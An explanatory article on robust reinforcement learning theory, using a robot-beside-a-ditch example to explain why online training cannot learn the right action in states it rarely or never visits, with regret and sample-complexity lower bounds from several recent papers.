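# Why online training cannot teach a learner about states it almost never visits, and what this means for robust reinforcement learning

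## What is robust reinforcement learning, and what does an online learner get to see?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to make a sequence of decisions by trying actions and observing the results. Robust reinforcement learning also requires the learned behaviour to work when the environment where people use it differs somewhat from the training environment.

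Robustness matters in healthcare, inventory control and driverless cars because trial and error in the real setting is costly or dangerous, so developers often train in a simulated environment and then move the result into the world. The mismatch between the two is commonly called the sim-to-real gap (Lu, Zhong and colleagues, 2024, *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Interactive Data Collection*). Before this paper, theory mostly assumed that the learner could obtain data about every situation that might matter after the move. A learner that trains online, by acting in the training environment and watching the result, sees only the situations that its own actions lead to, and a situation that was rare in training may become common after the move.

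### A robot beside a ditch

Suppose a robot walks along a path with a ditch beside it. At any moment it is in one of two states, on the path or in the ditch. A state describes the situation fully enough that the state and the next action together determine the probabilities of what happens next. On the path, the robot's only action is to walk on. In the ditch, it can try the left bank or the right bank.

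A transition probability is the chance of reaching a given next state from the present state after a given action. Suppose the robot falls into the ditch with probability 0.01 when it walks on. From the ditch, it gets back to the path with probability 0.8 by climbing the left bank and 0.3 by climbing the right. The reward is a number the robot receives at each step, here 1 on the path and 0 in the ditch. States, actions, transition probabilities and rewards together make up a Markov decision process, the standard model in reinforcement learning.

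An episode is one run of fixed length from the start state, and its number of steps is the horizon, H. Here H is 3 and every episode begins on the path. A policy is a rule that assigns an action (or a probability distribution over actions) to each state and step. The value of a policy at a state and step is the average total reward from following it from there to the end of the episode.

A state's value is the reward now plus the average value of the next state. This rule is called the Bellman equation, and it is easiest to apply backwards from the last step. At step 3 the path is worth 1 and the ditch 0, since nothing comes afterwards. At step 2 the path is worth 1 + 0.99 × 1 = 1.99, and the ditch is worth 0.8 to a robot that tries the left bank. At step 1 the path is therefore worth 1 + 0.99 × 1.99 + 0.01 × 0.8, or about 2.978.

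A robot that wrongly prefers the right bank has a value of about 2.973. It loses only 0.005 per episode to this mistake because it rarely gets the chance to make it.

### From one environment to a set of them

When the robot moves to a real path, the ground may be more slippery than in training, and nobody knows the new transition probabilities. In the robust approach, the designer chooses a set of environments that they consider possible and looks for a policy that does well in all of them. The training environment is called the nominal environment, and the set around it is the robust set (many papers say "uncertainty set"). The radius, ρ, limits how far a transition probability may move from its nominal value. A policy's worst-case environment is the one in the set where its expected total reward is lowest, and that reward is its robust value. An optimal robust policy has the highest robust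 value.

The idea goes back at least to Satia and Lave (1973), but its modern form rests on two papers from 2005. Iyengar (2005), circulated since 2002 as the report *Robust dynamic programming*, assigned each state-action pair a set of possible next-state distributions and scored a policy by its lowest expected reward over those sets. Nilim and El Ghaoui (2005), in *Robust Control of Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, treated the same problem as a game in which nature picks the transition probabilities that hurt the controller most. In their path-planning example, the robust strategy gave a much better worst-case travel time than the ordinary optimal strategy, even with only a rough guess at the amount of uncertainty.

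Both papers arrive at a version of the Bellman equation with one extra operation in it:

Vₕ(s) = maxₐ { rₕ(s, a) + min over P̃ in U(s, a) of Σ P̃(s′) Vₕ₊₁(s′) }

In this equation, called the robust Bellman equation, s is the state, a the action, h the step, rₕ(s, a) the reward and U(s, a) the part of the robust set for that state and action. The sum is over the possible next states s′, and the recursion starts from a value of zero after the last step. For each action, the inner minimum selects the permitted distribution P̃ with the lowest average future value. The outer maximum selects the action with the highest resulting value.

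Suppose ρ is 0.1 for the robot, and any transition probability can move by up to 0.1. The ditch is worth less than the path, so the worst case always shifts probability towards the ditch. The chance of falling rises from 0.01 to 0.11, the left bank works with probability 0.7, and the right bank works with probability 0.2. At step 2, the path is worth 1.89 and the ditch 0.7. At step 1, the path is worth 1 + 0.89 × 1.89 + 0.11 × 0.7, or about 2.759. If the robot uses the right bank instead of the left, the path at step 1 is worth 2.704.

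The left bank is the better choice in both calculations, but the shift increases the loss from choosing the wrong bank from 0.005 to 0.055 per episode. The loss is eleven times larger because the chance of being in the ditch at step 2 is 0.11 in the worst-case environment and 0.01 in the nominal one. The chance that a policy reaches a given state at a given step is called the visitation probability.

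The radius meant something slightly different in 2005 than it does in the online problem. Iyengar, like Nilim and El Ghaoui, considered transition probabilities estimated from limited data, and built the uncertainty sets from statistical confidence regions, which shrink as data accumulates. In sim-to-real transfer, the radius represents the difference between two environments, and more practice in one of them does not reduce that difference.

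Two related problems are also called robustness. One is corrupted training data, studied in work such as *Enhancing Robustness of Offline Reinforcement Learning Under Data Corruption via Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2025). There the records are falsified, whereas here every record is accurate and the environment changes afterwards. The other is attacks on observations, in which the robot receives a false reading of its state while the ground behaves as before. *Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) lists these attacks separately from changes in the environment itself.

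### Why each state and action gets its own set

The robust Bellman equation takes its minimum separately at each state and action. This is valid only if the robust set lets the transition probabilities at each state and action be chosen independently of those elsewhere. Iyengar called this property rectangularity, a term borrowed from economists' work on decisions under ambiguity. It resembles a rectangle in that any permitted width can go with any permitted height.

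Real uncertainty is often not rectangular. Rain might make the path slippery but also soften the bank, so that the robot's feet grip it better. In any one kind of weather, the robot then faces either a dangerous path or a difficult bank, but not both. A rectangular set ignores this connection and includes an environment with a wet path and a dry bank. The robust value can therefore be lower than the value in any weather that could occur. Iyengar acknowledged that an opponent who can choose such combinations is not always an appropriate model.

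Researchers accept the pessimism because the alternative is hard to compute with. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, shows that without rectangularity it can be NP-hard even to find the worst-case value of a fixed policy. (No efficient general method is known for NP-hard problems, and most computer scientists expect none.) The proof uses an environment in which the learner has no decisions to make. The states are the nodes of a network, only the start node pays a reward, and an imagined opponent chooses how the process moves along the links. A constraint tying all the states together prevents the opponent from keeping the process away from the start forever. The opponent then does the most harm by sending the process on a tour through every other node before it returns. Anyone who could compute the worst case could therefore also tell whether such a tour exists,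 which is a classic hard problem called the Hamiltonian cycle problem.

The best policy for a general set may also need to depend on the whole history, since early outcomes can reveal which environment the policy is in. For the rectangular sets used here, a policy that depends only on the current state and step is enough.

A middle course lets the opponent link its choices across the actions available in one state but keeps them independent between states. Grand-Clément shows that efficient methods still exist under this weaker condition. The online learning papers mostly use the stricter version, with a separate set for each state and action, and in episodes of fixed length they usually also let the opponent choose again at each step. Nilim and El Ghaoui explain the advantage of choosing again in *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, the short version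 of their work. The game seems hard to solve when the opponent must keep to a single choice throughout. Allowing a new choice at every step lets backward recursion solve the game with little more computation than the ordinary problem needs, and the answer is a safe bound for the harder game.

### Three measures of a shift

A designer needs a measure of distance between distributions to say that one lies within ρ of the nominal distribution, and three such measures are common. For an event with two outcomes, such as falling or staying on the path, let p be the nominal chance of a fall and p̃ the shifted one.

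Total variation is the amount of probability that has to move from some outcomes to others to turn one distribution into the other. For two outcomes it is simply

TV = |p̃ − p|

The chi-squared divergence squares the change in each outcome's probability, divides by the nominal probability of that outcome, and adds up the results:

χ² = (p̃ − p)² / p + (p̃ − p)² / (1 − p) = (p̃ − p)² / [p(1 − p)]

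The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average, under the shifted distribution, of the logarithm of the ratio between shifted and nominal probability:

KL = p̃ ln(p̃ / p) + (1 − p̃) ln[(1 − p̃) / (1 − p)]

The measures disagree most about rare events. In each row below the chance of a fall rises by one tenth.

| Nominal chance → shifted chance | Total variation | Chi-squared | KL |
|---|---|---|---|
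| 0.5 → 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| 0.01 → 0.11 | 0.1 | 1.01 | 0.17 |
| 0 → 0.1 | 0.1 | infinite | infinite |

A radius of 0.1 therefore means different things under the three measures, so results for one do not carry over to another just by keeping the same radius. The most important difference is in the last row. A total-variation set can include environments where events that are impossible under the nominal model can happen, while a chi-squared or KL set of any finite radius excludes all such environments.

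Papers define total variation in different ways, though. All three measures are f-divergences, which average some function of the ratio p̃/p, and under the usual definition of an f-divergence, the shifted distribution can include only outcomes that are possible in the nominal one. *Sample Complexity of Distributionally Robust Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning with Online Interaction* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses that definition. Lu and colleagues drop the restriction and measure total variation directly, so their set includes environments that lead to states the nominal environment never reaches. The worst case in such a set moves probability ρ from the best next states to the worst state of all, even if training never reaches that state.

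### What the learner may choose

So far we have assumed that the nominal transition probabilities are known, but a learner must estimate them from data. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) groups the theory by three ways of getting those data.

A generative model returns a sample next state for any state and action that the learner names. The learner could ask five hundred times what happens in the ditch after an attempt on the left bank, without falling in once. It therefore doesn't matter how hard a state is to reach, and theorists know fairly precisely how many queries suffice. Chen and colleagues use "simulator" to mean a generative model, but Lu and colleagues distinguish the two. The distinction is useful because many simulated environments can only run forward from a start state, and a learner limited to one of those does not have a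 generative model.

In the offline setting, the learner works from a fixed dataset that another policy collected, and it has no control over what was recorded. How well it can do depends on coverage, the degree to which the dataset includes the states and actions that matter in the worst-case environment. The dataset may be excellent if the earlier policy often fell into the ditch and tried both banks, but if that policy never fell, no analysis of the data can recover the missing information.

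Online interaction lies between the two. Before each episode the learner picks a policy, runs it from the start state to the end in the nominal environment, and may revise it in the light of what happened. It chooses actions, and it can reach a state only by way of actions that lead there. The robot cannot ask about the left bank. It has to fall in first, and since it has only one action on the path it can do nothing to hurry the fall along. In 1,000 episodes it can expect about ten chances to test a bank at step 2. (It may also be in the ditch at step 3, but by then the choice of bank has no consequence.)

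In ordinary reinforcement learning, good algorithms overcome this restriction by exploring, which means deliberately trying actions whose results are uncertain. The states that remain unexplored are those that no policy reaches often. Ignorance about them does little harm, because the finished policy will seldom reach them either. He et al. point out that this is no longer true in the robust problem, where a policy can often reach states in deployment that the learner hardly ever reached in training. They call the resulting shortage of relevant data an information deficit.

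### Keeping score

Theorists measure an online robust learner in two ways. Robust regret adds up, over K training episodes, the gap between the best possible robust value and the robust value of the policy that the learner used:

Regret(K) = Σ [V* − V(πₖ)], summed over k = 1, …, K

Here πₖ is the policy in episode k, V(πₖ) is its robust value from the start state, and V* is the highest robust value that any policy attains. If the regret grows in proportion to K, the average gap between V(πₖ) and V* does not shrink towards zero. If the regret grows more slowly, say in proportion to √K, the gap does shrink towards zero.

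Sample complexity is the amount of data a learner needs to return a policy whose robust value is within a chosen tolerance ε of the best. Lu and colleagues count episodes. *ORVIT* (2025) and *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation* (2025) count steps, T = KH, so their figures are larger by a factor of H for the same amount of training. A regret bound also gives a bound on sample complexity. A learner that returns one of its K policies at random has an expected gap of Regret(K)/K, so if the regret is at most c√K for some constant c, K = c²/ε² episodes are enough to bring that gap to at most ε.

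Robust regret measures how much worse than necessary the robot's current policy would do in a worst-case environment that the robot has never entered. The robot trains on the nominal path and collects only nominal rewards, so it does not suffer this loss during training. A robot that keeps to the right bank for 1,000 episodes forgoes about 5 units of reward in training but accumulates a robust regret of 55. The learner cannot read its robust regret off its rewards and can only infer it from whatever data it has about the banks.

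About ten visits to the ditch make the inference feasible, since success rates of 0.8 and 0.3 are far enough apart to show up in a few trials of each. If the nominal chance of a fall is one in a million, the 1,000 episodes will almost certainly contain no falls. In the worst-case environment under total variation with ρ = 0.1, the robot is still in the ditch at the second step of about one episode in ten. Lu and colleagues prove that when the nominal chance is exactly zero, there are problems of this kind on which every algorithm's robust regret grows in proportion to K.

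## Why can no amount of practice reveal a state that is never reached?

Lu and colleagues prove their result with a two-state example. It closely resembles the robot's problem and has the same rewards, horizon and start state, but during training a robot that walks on now always stays on the path.

One bank of the ditch gets the robot out with probability p, and the other with a lower probability q. The left bank is better if a hidden parameter θ is 0, and the right bank is better if θ is 1. Nothing else differs, so there are only two possible training environments. The learner may know everything except θ, including p, q, the rewards, the radius and the fact that the true environment is one of these two.

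### The robust values

Let ρ = 0.1, p = 0.9 and q = 0.2, with total variation as the distance. In the worst case, the chance of a fall rises from 0 to 0.1. In the ditch, the probability that the better bank works drops from 0.9 to 0.8, and the probability that the worse bank works drops from 0.2 to 0.1.

The robust Bellman equation gives these values, working backwards from the last step:

| Step and state | Policy that picks the better bank | Policy that picks the worse bank |
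|---|---|---|
| Step 3, path | 1 | 1 |
| Step 3, ditch | 0 | 0 |
| Step 2, path | 1 + 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 1.9 | 1.9 |
| Step 2, ditch | 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 | 0.1 × 1 = 0.1 |
| Step 1, path | 1 + 0.9 × 1.9 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 2.79 | 1 + 0.9 × 1.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 2.72 |

The gap at the start is 0.07. It is the worst-case chance of being in the ditch at step 2, which is ρ, times the loss from choosing the wrong bank there, which is p − q:

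gap = ρ(p − q) = 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.07

The second factor does not contain ρ because the shift lowers both success rates by the same amount. Doubling the radius to 0.2 therefore doubles the gap, to 0.14. The example requires ρ to be at most q, since otherwise the worse bank's success rate would reach zero before the shift was complete.

Lu and colleagues obtain the same product from a general lemma. The lemma sums how much another policy would lose by acting differently at each state the best robust policy reaches in its own worst-case environment. This sum is a lower bound on the other policy's loss in robust value. Here every term is zero except the one for the ditch at step 2.

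In training, both policies earn exactly 3, the highest possible total, so the learner cannot tell from its rewards that one of them is worse.

### The data are the same in both worlds

Every training episode consists of three steps on the path, each with a reward of 1. In the original example, the learner can choose between two actions on the path, but both have the same effect. The records of two episodes can therefore differ only in the actions, which come from the learner's own policy.

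The probability of a given record is the product of the probabilities of each action under the policy and each transition in the training environment. All the transitions go from path to path, so each has probability 1. The parameter θ affects only the transitions out of the ditch, and none of those appears in the product. The record therefore has the same probability whichever bank is better.

The learner's data have the same distribution in both worlds, even though it changes its policy as data come in. Before the first episode it has no data, so it chooses its first policy in the same way in both. The first record therefore has the same distribution in both worlds, and so does the second policy, which depends only on that record and perhaps on random numbers. The same reasoning applies to each later episode, up to episode K. It holds for every algorithm, including one with unlimited memory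 and computing power.

The likelihood ratio between the two worlds is always 1. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior odds by this ratio, so a learner that starts out giving the left bank a 50% or 90% chance of being the better one still gives it the same chance after a million episodes. θ is therefore an unobservable parameter, meaning that it has no effect on the data the learner can collect.

No statistical test can get around this. Suppose a test uses all the data to pick the better bank, and let y be the probability that it picks the left one. Since the data have the same distribution in both worlds, y is the same in both. The test is wrong with probability 1 − y in the left-bank world and y in the right-bank world. These error rates add up to 1, so at least one of them is 1/2 or more. No test can therefore guarantee a lower error rate than a coin flip, which is wrong with probability 1/2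 in both worlds.

Deliberate exploration does not help either. Exploration algorithms commonly add a bonus to the estimated value of actions the learner has seldom tried, which makes policies that lead to those actions look attractive. In the algorithm of He and colleagues, for example, the bonus under total variation shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of trials. But no action on the path leads to the ditch, so the bonus cannot draw the robot there. The robot therefore never tries either bank, and both keep the same maximal bonus and the same estimated value. The algorithm's choice of bank depends only on how it breaks ties, and any fixed tie-breaking rule is wrong in one of the two worlds.

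### From a coin flip to linear regret

Let xₖ be the probability that the policy in episode k would try the left bank if the robot were in the ditch at step 2. The robust regret of that episode is 0.07(1 − xₖ) in the left-bank world and 0.07xₖ in the right-bank world, so the two regrets sum to 0.07 for any xₖ.

Because xₖ has the same distribution in both worlds, the expected regrets also add up to 0.07 for each episode. Over K episodes they add up to 0.07K, so in at least one world the expected regret is 0.035K or more. In general the bound is

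expected Regret(K) ≥ ρ(p − q)K/2 in at least one of the two worlds

This comes to 35 after 1,000 episodes and 35,000 after a million. The average per episode stays at 0.035 or more, however long the robot practises.

A learner can still do well by luck. One that always chooses the left bank has no robust regret in the left-bank world, but it loses 0.07 per episode in the right-bank world. The bound limits what an algorithm can guarantee without knowing which world it is in. A policy that picks a bank at random with equal probability loses 0.035 in each world, so nobody can improve the bound for this example.

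The same limit applies to sample complexity. If the tolerance ε is below 0.035, no single policy is within ε of the best in both worlds. However many episodes the learner trains for, in at least one of the two worlds it returns a policy within ε of the best at most half the time. Lu and colleagues list the general online problem as "intractable" in a table that compares sources of data, and explain that in the hard cases no finite number of samples is enough.

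Guessing does even worse when there are more actions to choose from. Suppose the ditch had ten ways out, one with a success rate of 0.9 and nine with 0.2. There would be ten possible worlds, and a random guess would be wrong nine times in ten. By the same averaging argument, the expected robust regret in at least one world would be 0.063 or more per episode.

### Longer episodes

The two-state example has a fixed horizon of three steps. To show how the loss grows with the horizon, Lu and colleagues join H copies of it into one episode of 3H steps. The only change is that, at the first step of each copy, the bad state also gives a reward of 1 and always leads to the good state. The ditch is harmless at that step, so a robot that ended the previous copy in the ditch starts the next one with no disadvantage.

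This reset makes the copies separate, so their losses add up. In each copy, the worst case puts the robot in the ditch at the second step with probability ρ, and there the robot needs the same missing fact. With the numbers above, ten copies make a 30-step episode in which the best robust policy is worth 27.9 and a policy that always chooses the worse bank is worth 27.2. The expected robust regret in one of the two worlds is then at least 0.35 per episode.

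The general bound is Ω(ρHK), meaning that the robust regret is at least some positive constant times ρHK. The constant accounts for p − q, the factor of one half and the difference between H and 3H. Since the reward at each step is at most 1, no algorithm's robust regret can exceed the number of steps times K. For a fixed radius, the regret in the hard example is therefore a fixed fraction of the largest regret any algorithm could have.

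### Support shift and the other premises

The support of a distribution is the set of outcomes that have positive probability. When the learner is on the path, the nominal distribution over next states has only the path in its support, while the worst-case distribution also includes the ditch. Lu and colleagues call this mismatch support shift. They also use the term for states that training can reach only with a tiny probability.

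Support shift is possible here because the robust set may include next states that never occur in training. If total variation were defined to exclude such states, the robust set for the path would contain only the nominal distribution. The robot would then never end up in the ditch, even in the worst case, so both policies would have a robust value of 3. The learner would have no robust regret, although it would know no more about the banks than before.

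Another premise is that no episode starts in the ditch, though the start state can otherwise vary. If one episode in ten began there, and the banks worked the same way at every step, the robot would have about 100 chances to test them in 1,000 episodes, more than enough to find the better one.

The argument also assumes that θ is independent of everything the learner can observe elsewhere. If the robot regularly crossed a second ditch in training, and its designer knew that the same bank was better at both, data from the second ditch would reveal θ. The theorem excludes such links because it assumes that the transition probabilities at each state are unrelated to those at other states.

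Finally, the choice in the ditch has to affect the reward. If p and q were equal, the robot could choose either bank and lose nothing. The same would be true in an episode of two steps, since the robot would reach the ditch at the last step, when climbing out no longer earns anything. Three steps is the shortest horizon at which the choice matters, because the robot needs one step to fall, one to choose a bank and one to earn reward on the path again. If the ditch were a fail-state, which gives no reward and which the robot can never leave, θ would not matter at any horizon. A common assumption that makes online learning possible builds on this fact.

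These premises can also hold when several learners act in the same environment. Farhat, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Sample-Efficient Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Online Interaction*, study robust Markov games, in which each learner has its own rewards and its own robust set. They measure regret by the most that any one learner could add to its robust value by changing its policy while the others kept theirs. With total-variation sets, they prove that there is a game in which every online algorithm has an expected regret of at least order

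ρK × min{H, A₁ × A₂ × … × Aₘ}

where Aᵢ is the number of actions available to learner i and m is the number of learners. The product counts the combinations of actions that the learners can take together. Five learners with four actions each have 1,024 combinations, so for any horizon up to 1,024 the bound is again of order ρHK.

### Why a generative model makes the problem easy

The learner lacks a fact about the training environment. It does not need data from the place where people will use the robot, because the designer has already chosen the radius and the worst case can be calculated. If the learner had the left bank's success probability in training, 0.9, it could subtract 0.1 to get the robust value of 0.8 without encountering a slippery path.

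With a generative model, the learner can get this fact directly. It queries the left bank ten times and concludes that the left bank is better if at least six attempts succeed. This rule is wrong about 0.2% of the time in the left-bank world, where each attempt succeeds with probability 0.9, and about 0.6% of the time in the right-bank world, where the probability is 0.2.

Ten queries are therefore enough to answer a question that the learner could only guess at, with even odds, after a million episodes of practice. Lu and colleagues point out that earlier methods can efficiently solve any problem with this kind of robust set if they have a generative model or a fixed dataset with good coverage.

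## How many episodes does it take when the state is rare but reachable?

Suppose the robot does fall into the ditch in training, but only about once in a million episodes. Each fall lets it try an action there and see the result, so the data now differ slightly between the possible worlds. With enough episodes, the learner can find out which action is best. The number it needs depends on how often the robot falls and how much it learns from each fall.

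He and colleagues answer this by adapting a standard proof about bandit problems, in which a learner repeatedly chooses among actions with unknown average rewards and has no states to move between. Like the argument for the unreachable ditch, the proof shows that any algorithm must do badly in at least one of two similar environments.

### Two environments that differ in one average

Each episode has two steps. The robot starts on the path, and whatever it does, it falls into the ditch with probability p and otherwise reaches a safe stretch of path, where it receives a reward of 1. In the ditch, the robot picks one of A actions and receives a reward drawn from a normal distribution with variance 1. Two steps are enough because the robot receives this reward immediately after it acts.

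In the first environment, the first action in the ditch gives an average reward of Δ and every other action gives 0. The second environment is the same, except that one of the other actions, c, gives an average reward of 2Δ. The robot should therefore choose the first action in the first environment and c in the second.

Since Δ is less than 1/2, the ditch always gives a lower average reward than the path. In the worst case, the chance of a fall therefore rises from p to p̃, the highest value the robust set allows, for every policy and in both environments. Under total variation, p̃ is p + ρ. The two definitions of total variation agree here because a fall is already possible in training.

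For each algorithm, He and colleagues let c be the action, other than the first, that the algorithm would try least often in the ditch if it were run in the first environment. This is legitimate because a lower bound only has to show that each algorithm does badly in some environment, and that environment can differ from one algorithm to the next.

### How much the data reveal

The robot cannot make a fall more likely, so in K episodes it can expect to visit the ditch Kp times. It can expect to try the A − 1 actions other than the first at most Kp times in total, and so to try c at most Kp/(A − 1) times. Only tries of c help the learner tell the two environments apart.

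The KL divergence, used earlier to measure a shift in transition probabilities, can also measure how easily a learner can use data to distinguish two environments. It was zero in the example of the ditch that the robot never reached, because the likelihood ratio was always 1.

Here only the rewards from action c can make the ratio differ from 1. The transition probabilities and the probabilities of the algorithm's choices given the same history are equal in both environments, so they cancel as before.

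The general rule is known as the divergence decomposition:

KL(data₁, data₂) = Σⱼ E₁[Tⱼ] × KL(Rⱼ, R′ⱼ)

Here Tⱼ is the number of times the learner tries action j, E₁ is the average in the first environment, and Rⱼ and R′ⱼ are the reward distributions of action j in the two environments. The total information is the sum, over all actions, of the expected number of tries times the information from one try. The rule holds no matter how the algorithm adapts to its data.

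For two normal distributions with variance 1, the divergence is half the squared difference between their averages. One try of c therefore contributes (2Δ)²/2 = 2Δ², and altogether

KL(data₁, data₂) ≤ 2Δ²Kp/(A − 1)

Because Δ is squared, halving it quadruples the number of tries the learner needs to detect the difference. *On Lower Bounds for Regret in Reinforcement Learning* (2016) attributes the corresponding result for bandits to the fact that n observations determine an average only to within about 1/√n. It also points out that learning the transition probabilities between two states is equivalent to learning the average of a reward that is either 0 or 1. Therefore, it makes little difference that the hidden fact, which was earlier the chance of climbing out, is now a reward.

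### From a small divergence to unavoidable errors

The next step is to turn the divergence into a limit on what a learner can infer. The Bretagnolle–Huber inequality states that for any two distributions P and Q, and any event E,

P(E) + Q(not E) ≥ ½ exp(−KL(P, Q))

Let P and Q be the distributions of the data in the first and second environments, and let E be the event that a test picks the second. Then P(E) is the test's error rate in the first environment, and Q(not E) is its error rate in the second. If the divergence between P and Q is small, the two error rates cannot both be small.

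The Bretagnolle–Huber inequality is not exact. When the divergence is zero, the error rates add up to 1, as they did for the ditch that the robot never reached, but the inequality guarantees only that they add up to at least 1/2. Pinsker's inequality gives a lower bound of 1 − √(KL/2) on the same sum. This bound is exact at zero divergence but gives no information once the divergence reaches 2, whereas the Bretagnolle–Huber bound stays positive for any finite divergence.

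Let p = 10⁻⁶, ρ = 0.1 and Δ = 0.1, so that p̃ is about 0.1. Suppose the robot has only two actions in the ditch, so the learner has to determine whether the second gives an average reward of 0 or 0.2, and that the robot tries this action every time it falls. The table shows the learner's progress.

| Tries of the second action | Episodes needed on average | Divergence | Lower bound on the larger error rate | Error rate of the best test |
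|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 25% | 50% |
| 25 | 25 million | 0.5 | 15% | 31% |
| 50 | 50 million | 1 | 9% | 24% |
| 100 | 100 million | 2 | 3% | 16% |
| 270 | 270 million | 5.4 | 0.1% | 5% |

The best test averages the observed rewards and picks the second environment if the average is above 0.1. It becomes useful at around 50 tries, or 50 million episodes, when the divergence reaches 1. Reaching an error rate of 5% takes more than five times as many episodes.

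If an episode took one second to simulate, 50 million episodes would take about 19 months on one machine, or 14 hours on a thousand machines running in parallel. A developer might well pay for that. But if the chance of a fall were one in a billion, the same thousand machines would need about 19 months.

The search takes longer when there are more actions. With ten actions in the ditch, nine of them share the visits in which the learner does not take the first, so the least-tried one gets at most a ninth of all visits. The learner may then need 450 million episodes to try it 50 times.

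### From errors to robust regret

He and colleagues connect these errors to robust regret by counting the episodes in which the policy would choose the first action if the robot fell into the ditch. The policy specifies an action for the ditch in every episode, even though the robot almost never has to use it.

If the policy would choose the first action in at most half of the episodes, it is wrong in at least K/2 episodes in the first environment. Each of these episodes adds p̃Δ to the robust regret. If it would choose the first action in more than half of the episodes, it is wrong in more than K/2 episodes in the second environment, and again each adds at least p̃Δ. Applying the Bretagnolle–Huber inequality to these two cases gives

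Regret₁(K) + Regret₂(K) ≥ (p̃KΔ/4) exp(−KL(data₁, data₂))

where the regrets are expected values in the two environments.

A larger Δ makes each mistake more costly but also makes the environments easier to tell apart. He and colleagues balance these effects by setting

Δ = √((A − 1)/(4Kp))

With this choice the divergence is at most 1/2, however large K is. The difference between the environments is then just small enough to stay hidden for K episodes. Substituting it into the previous bound shows that in at least one of the two environments

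expected Regret(K) ≥ 0.038 × p̃ × √((A − 1)K/p)

Dividing by K gives the average per episode, which is at least 0.038 × p̃ × √((A − 1)/(Kp)). For a given p̃ and number of actions, this bound depends only on Kp, the expected number of falls. If falls into the ditch become ten times rarer in training, the learner needs ten times as many episodes to bring the bound down to the same level.

The hard environment changes with K because Δ does. In any one environment the gap is fixed, and a good algorithm eventually detects it. The bound therefore means that for each training budget there is a gap large enough to matter that the learner is likely to miss.

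### The visitation ratio

He and colleagues state this result in terms of the supremal visitation ratio, C_vr. For each policy, step and state, they divide the probability of visiting the state in the policy's worst-case environment by the probability of visiting it in the nominal environment. C_vr is the largest of these ratios.

C_vr is 1 if the environment cannot change, because the two probabilities are then equal. It is 11 for the first robot, whose chance of falling rose from 0.01 to 0.11. It is p̃/p, or about 100,000, for the one-in-a-million ditch, and infinite for a ditch that training never reaches.

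Since C_vr is p̃/p in the three-state example, the lower bound becomes

expected Regret(K) ≥ 0.038 × √p̃ × √(C_vr(A − 1)K)

He et al. state their theorem in the shorter form Ω(√(C_vr K)), which treats p̃ and A as constants. They also prove that the robust regret of their ORBIT algorithm grows at the same rate in C_vr and K, apart from logarithmic factors, so nobody can improve the lower bound in those two quantities by more than such factors.

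The shorter form can mislead if p̃ is small. Suppose the robot reaches a dangerous culvert only after three slips in a row, each with probability 0.01 in training and 0.11 after the shift. Suppose also that the shift cannot put it there directly. Its chance of reaching the culvert is one in a million in training and about 0.0013 in the worst case. C_vr is then 1,331, even though no single slip is very rare, and each further slip in the chain would multiply it by 11. But the robot seldom reaches the culvert even in the worst case, so the lower bound is about 75 times smaller than for a ditch with the same p and a p̃ of 0.1. The hardest states to prepare for are those that are very rare in training and common after the shift.

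### Why ordinary reinforcement learning can ignore the ditch

In the one-in-a-million example, a robot that takes the wrong action in the ditch loses Δ = 0.1 each time it falls in. Its average loss per episode is pΔ = 10⁻⁷ in training and p̃Δ, or about 10⁻², in the worst-case environment.

The learner needs 50 million episodes to begin to tell the actions apart. Over those episodes, a robot that always chooses the wrong action in the rare state loses about 5 units of reward in training, out of a total of about 50 million, but its robust regret is about 500,000. The mistake is therefore negligible for an ordinary learner but not for a robust learner with the same data.

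The lower bounds for robust and ordinary regret also differ by a factor of C_vr. The same proof works for ordinary regret if the loss from a mistake is calculated with p instead of p̃. With two actions and 50 million episodes, ordinary regret must be at least about 0.27 in one of the two environments, and robust regret must be at least about 27,000.

Ordinary reinforcement learning systematically uses the fact that rare states matter little. In *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues (2020) study a learner that first explores without seeing any rewards and must then find a good policy for whatever rewards it is given. They call a state δ-significant at a given step if some policy reaches it at that step with probability at least δ. One state in their illustration is visited with probability at most 10⁻⁶ under any policy, so it is insignificant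 when δ is 10⁻⁵.

For a learner that must come within ε of the best value, they set δ to ε/(2SH²), where S is the number of states. A mistake in one state reduces the total reward by at most H, the largest possible total. There are SH combinations of state and step, and the learner reaches each insignificant one with probability below δ. Ignoring all of them therefore loses at most SH × δ × H = ε/2.

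In the three-state example with ε = 0.01, the threshold is about 0.0004, which is about 400 times the chance of a fall, so the learner can ignore the ditch and still meet its target.

The argument fails for a robust learner because its policy may reach an insignificant state up to C_vr times as often in the worst case. To keep the same guarantee by the same arithmetic, the learner would have to divide the threshold by C_vr. The new threshold would be about 4 × 10⁻⁹, and the ditch would count as significant. In the method of Jin and colleagues, the number of episodes needed to learn to reach the significant states grows roughly in proportion to 1/δ, so the lower threshold would multiply that number by about C_vr.

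Their method also shows how far exploration can go. For each state and step, it creates an artificial reward for being in that state at that step and runs an existing algorithm to find policies that earn the reward. It then gathers data by choosing among these policies at random. The data include each action in each significant state at least 1/(2SAH) times as often as the best possible policy could produce it. Even so, the method cannot make the robot fall more than once in a million episodes on average.

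### When the number of episodes grows exponentially

The choice of Δ in the proof works only if Kp > A − 1, because otherwise Δ would be 1/2 or more. For smaller K, the same calculation with Δ just below 1/2 gives a lower bound of about 0.038 × p̃K. So in at least one of the environments, the robust regret grows in proportion to K until the learner can expect about A − 1 falls, which takes (A − 1)/p episodes. After that, the lower bound grows only as √K.

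With two actions and p equal to one in a million, this first phase lasts about a million episodes. The phase gets longer as p approaches zero, and it never ends if training never reaches the ditch. The linear regret that Lu and colleagues prove for such states is the limiting case.

He and colleagues use this dependence on p to construct problems that are exponentially hard. For total variation they set the radius to 1/2 and the nominal chance of reaching the ditch to

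p = 1/(2²ᴬ⁺¹ − 2)

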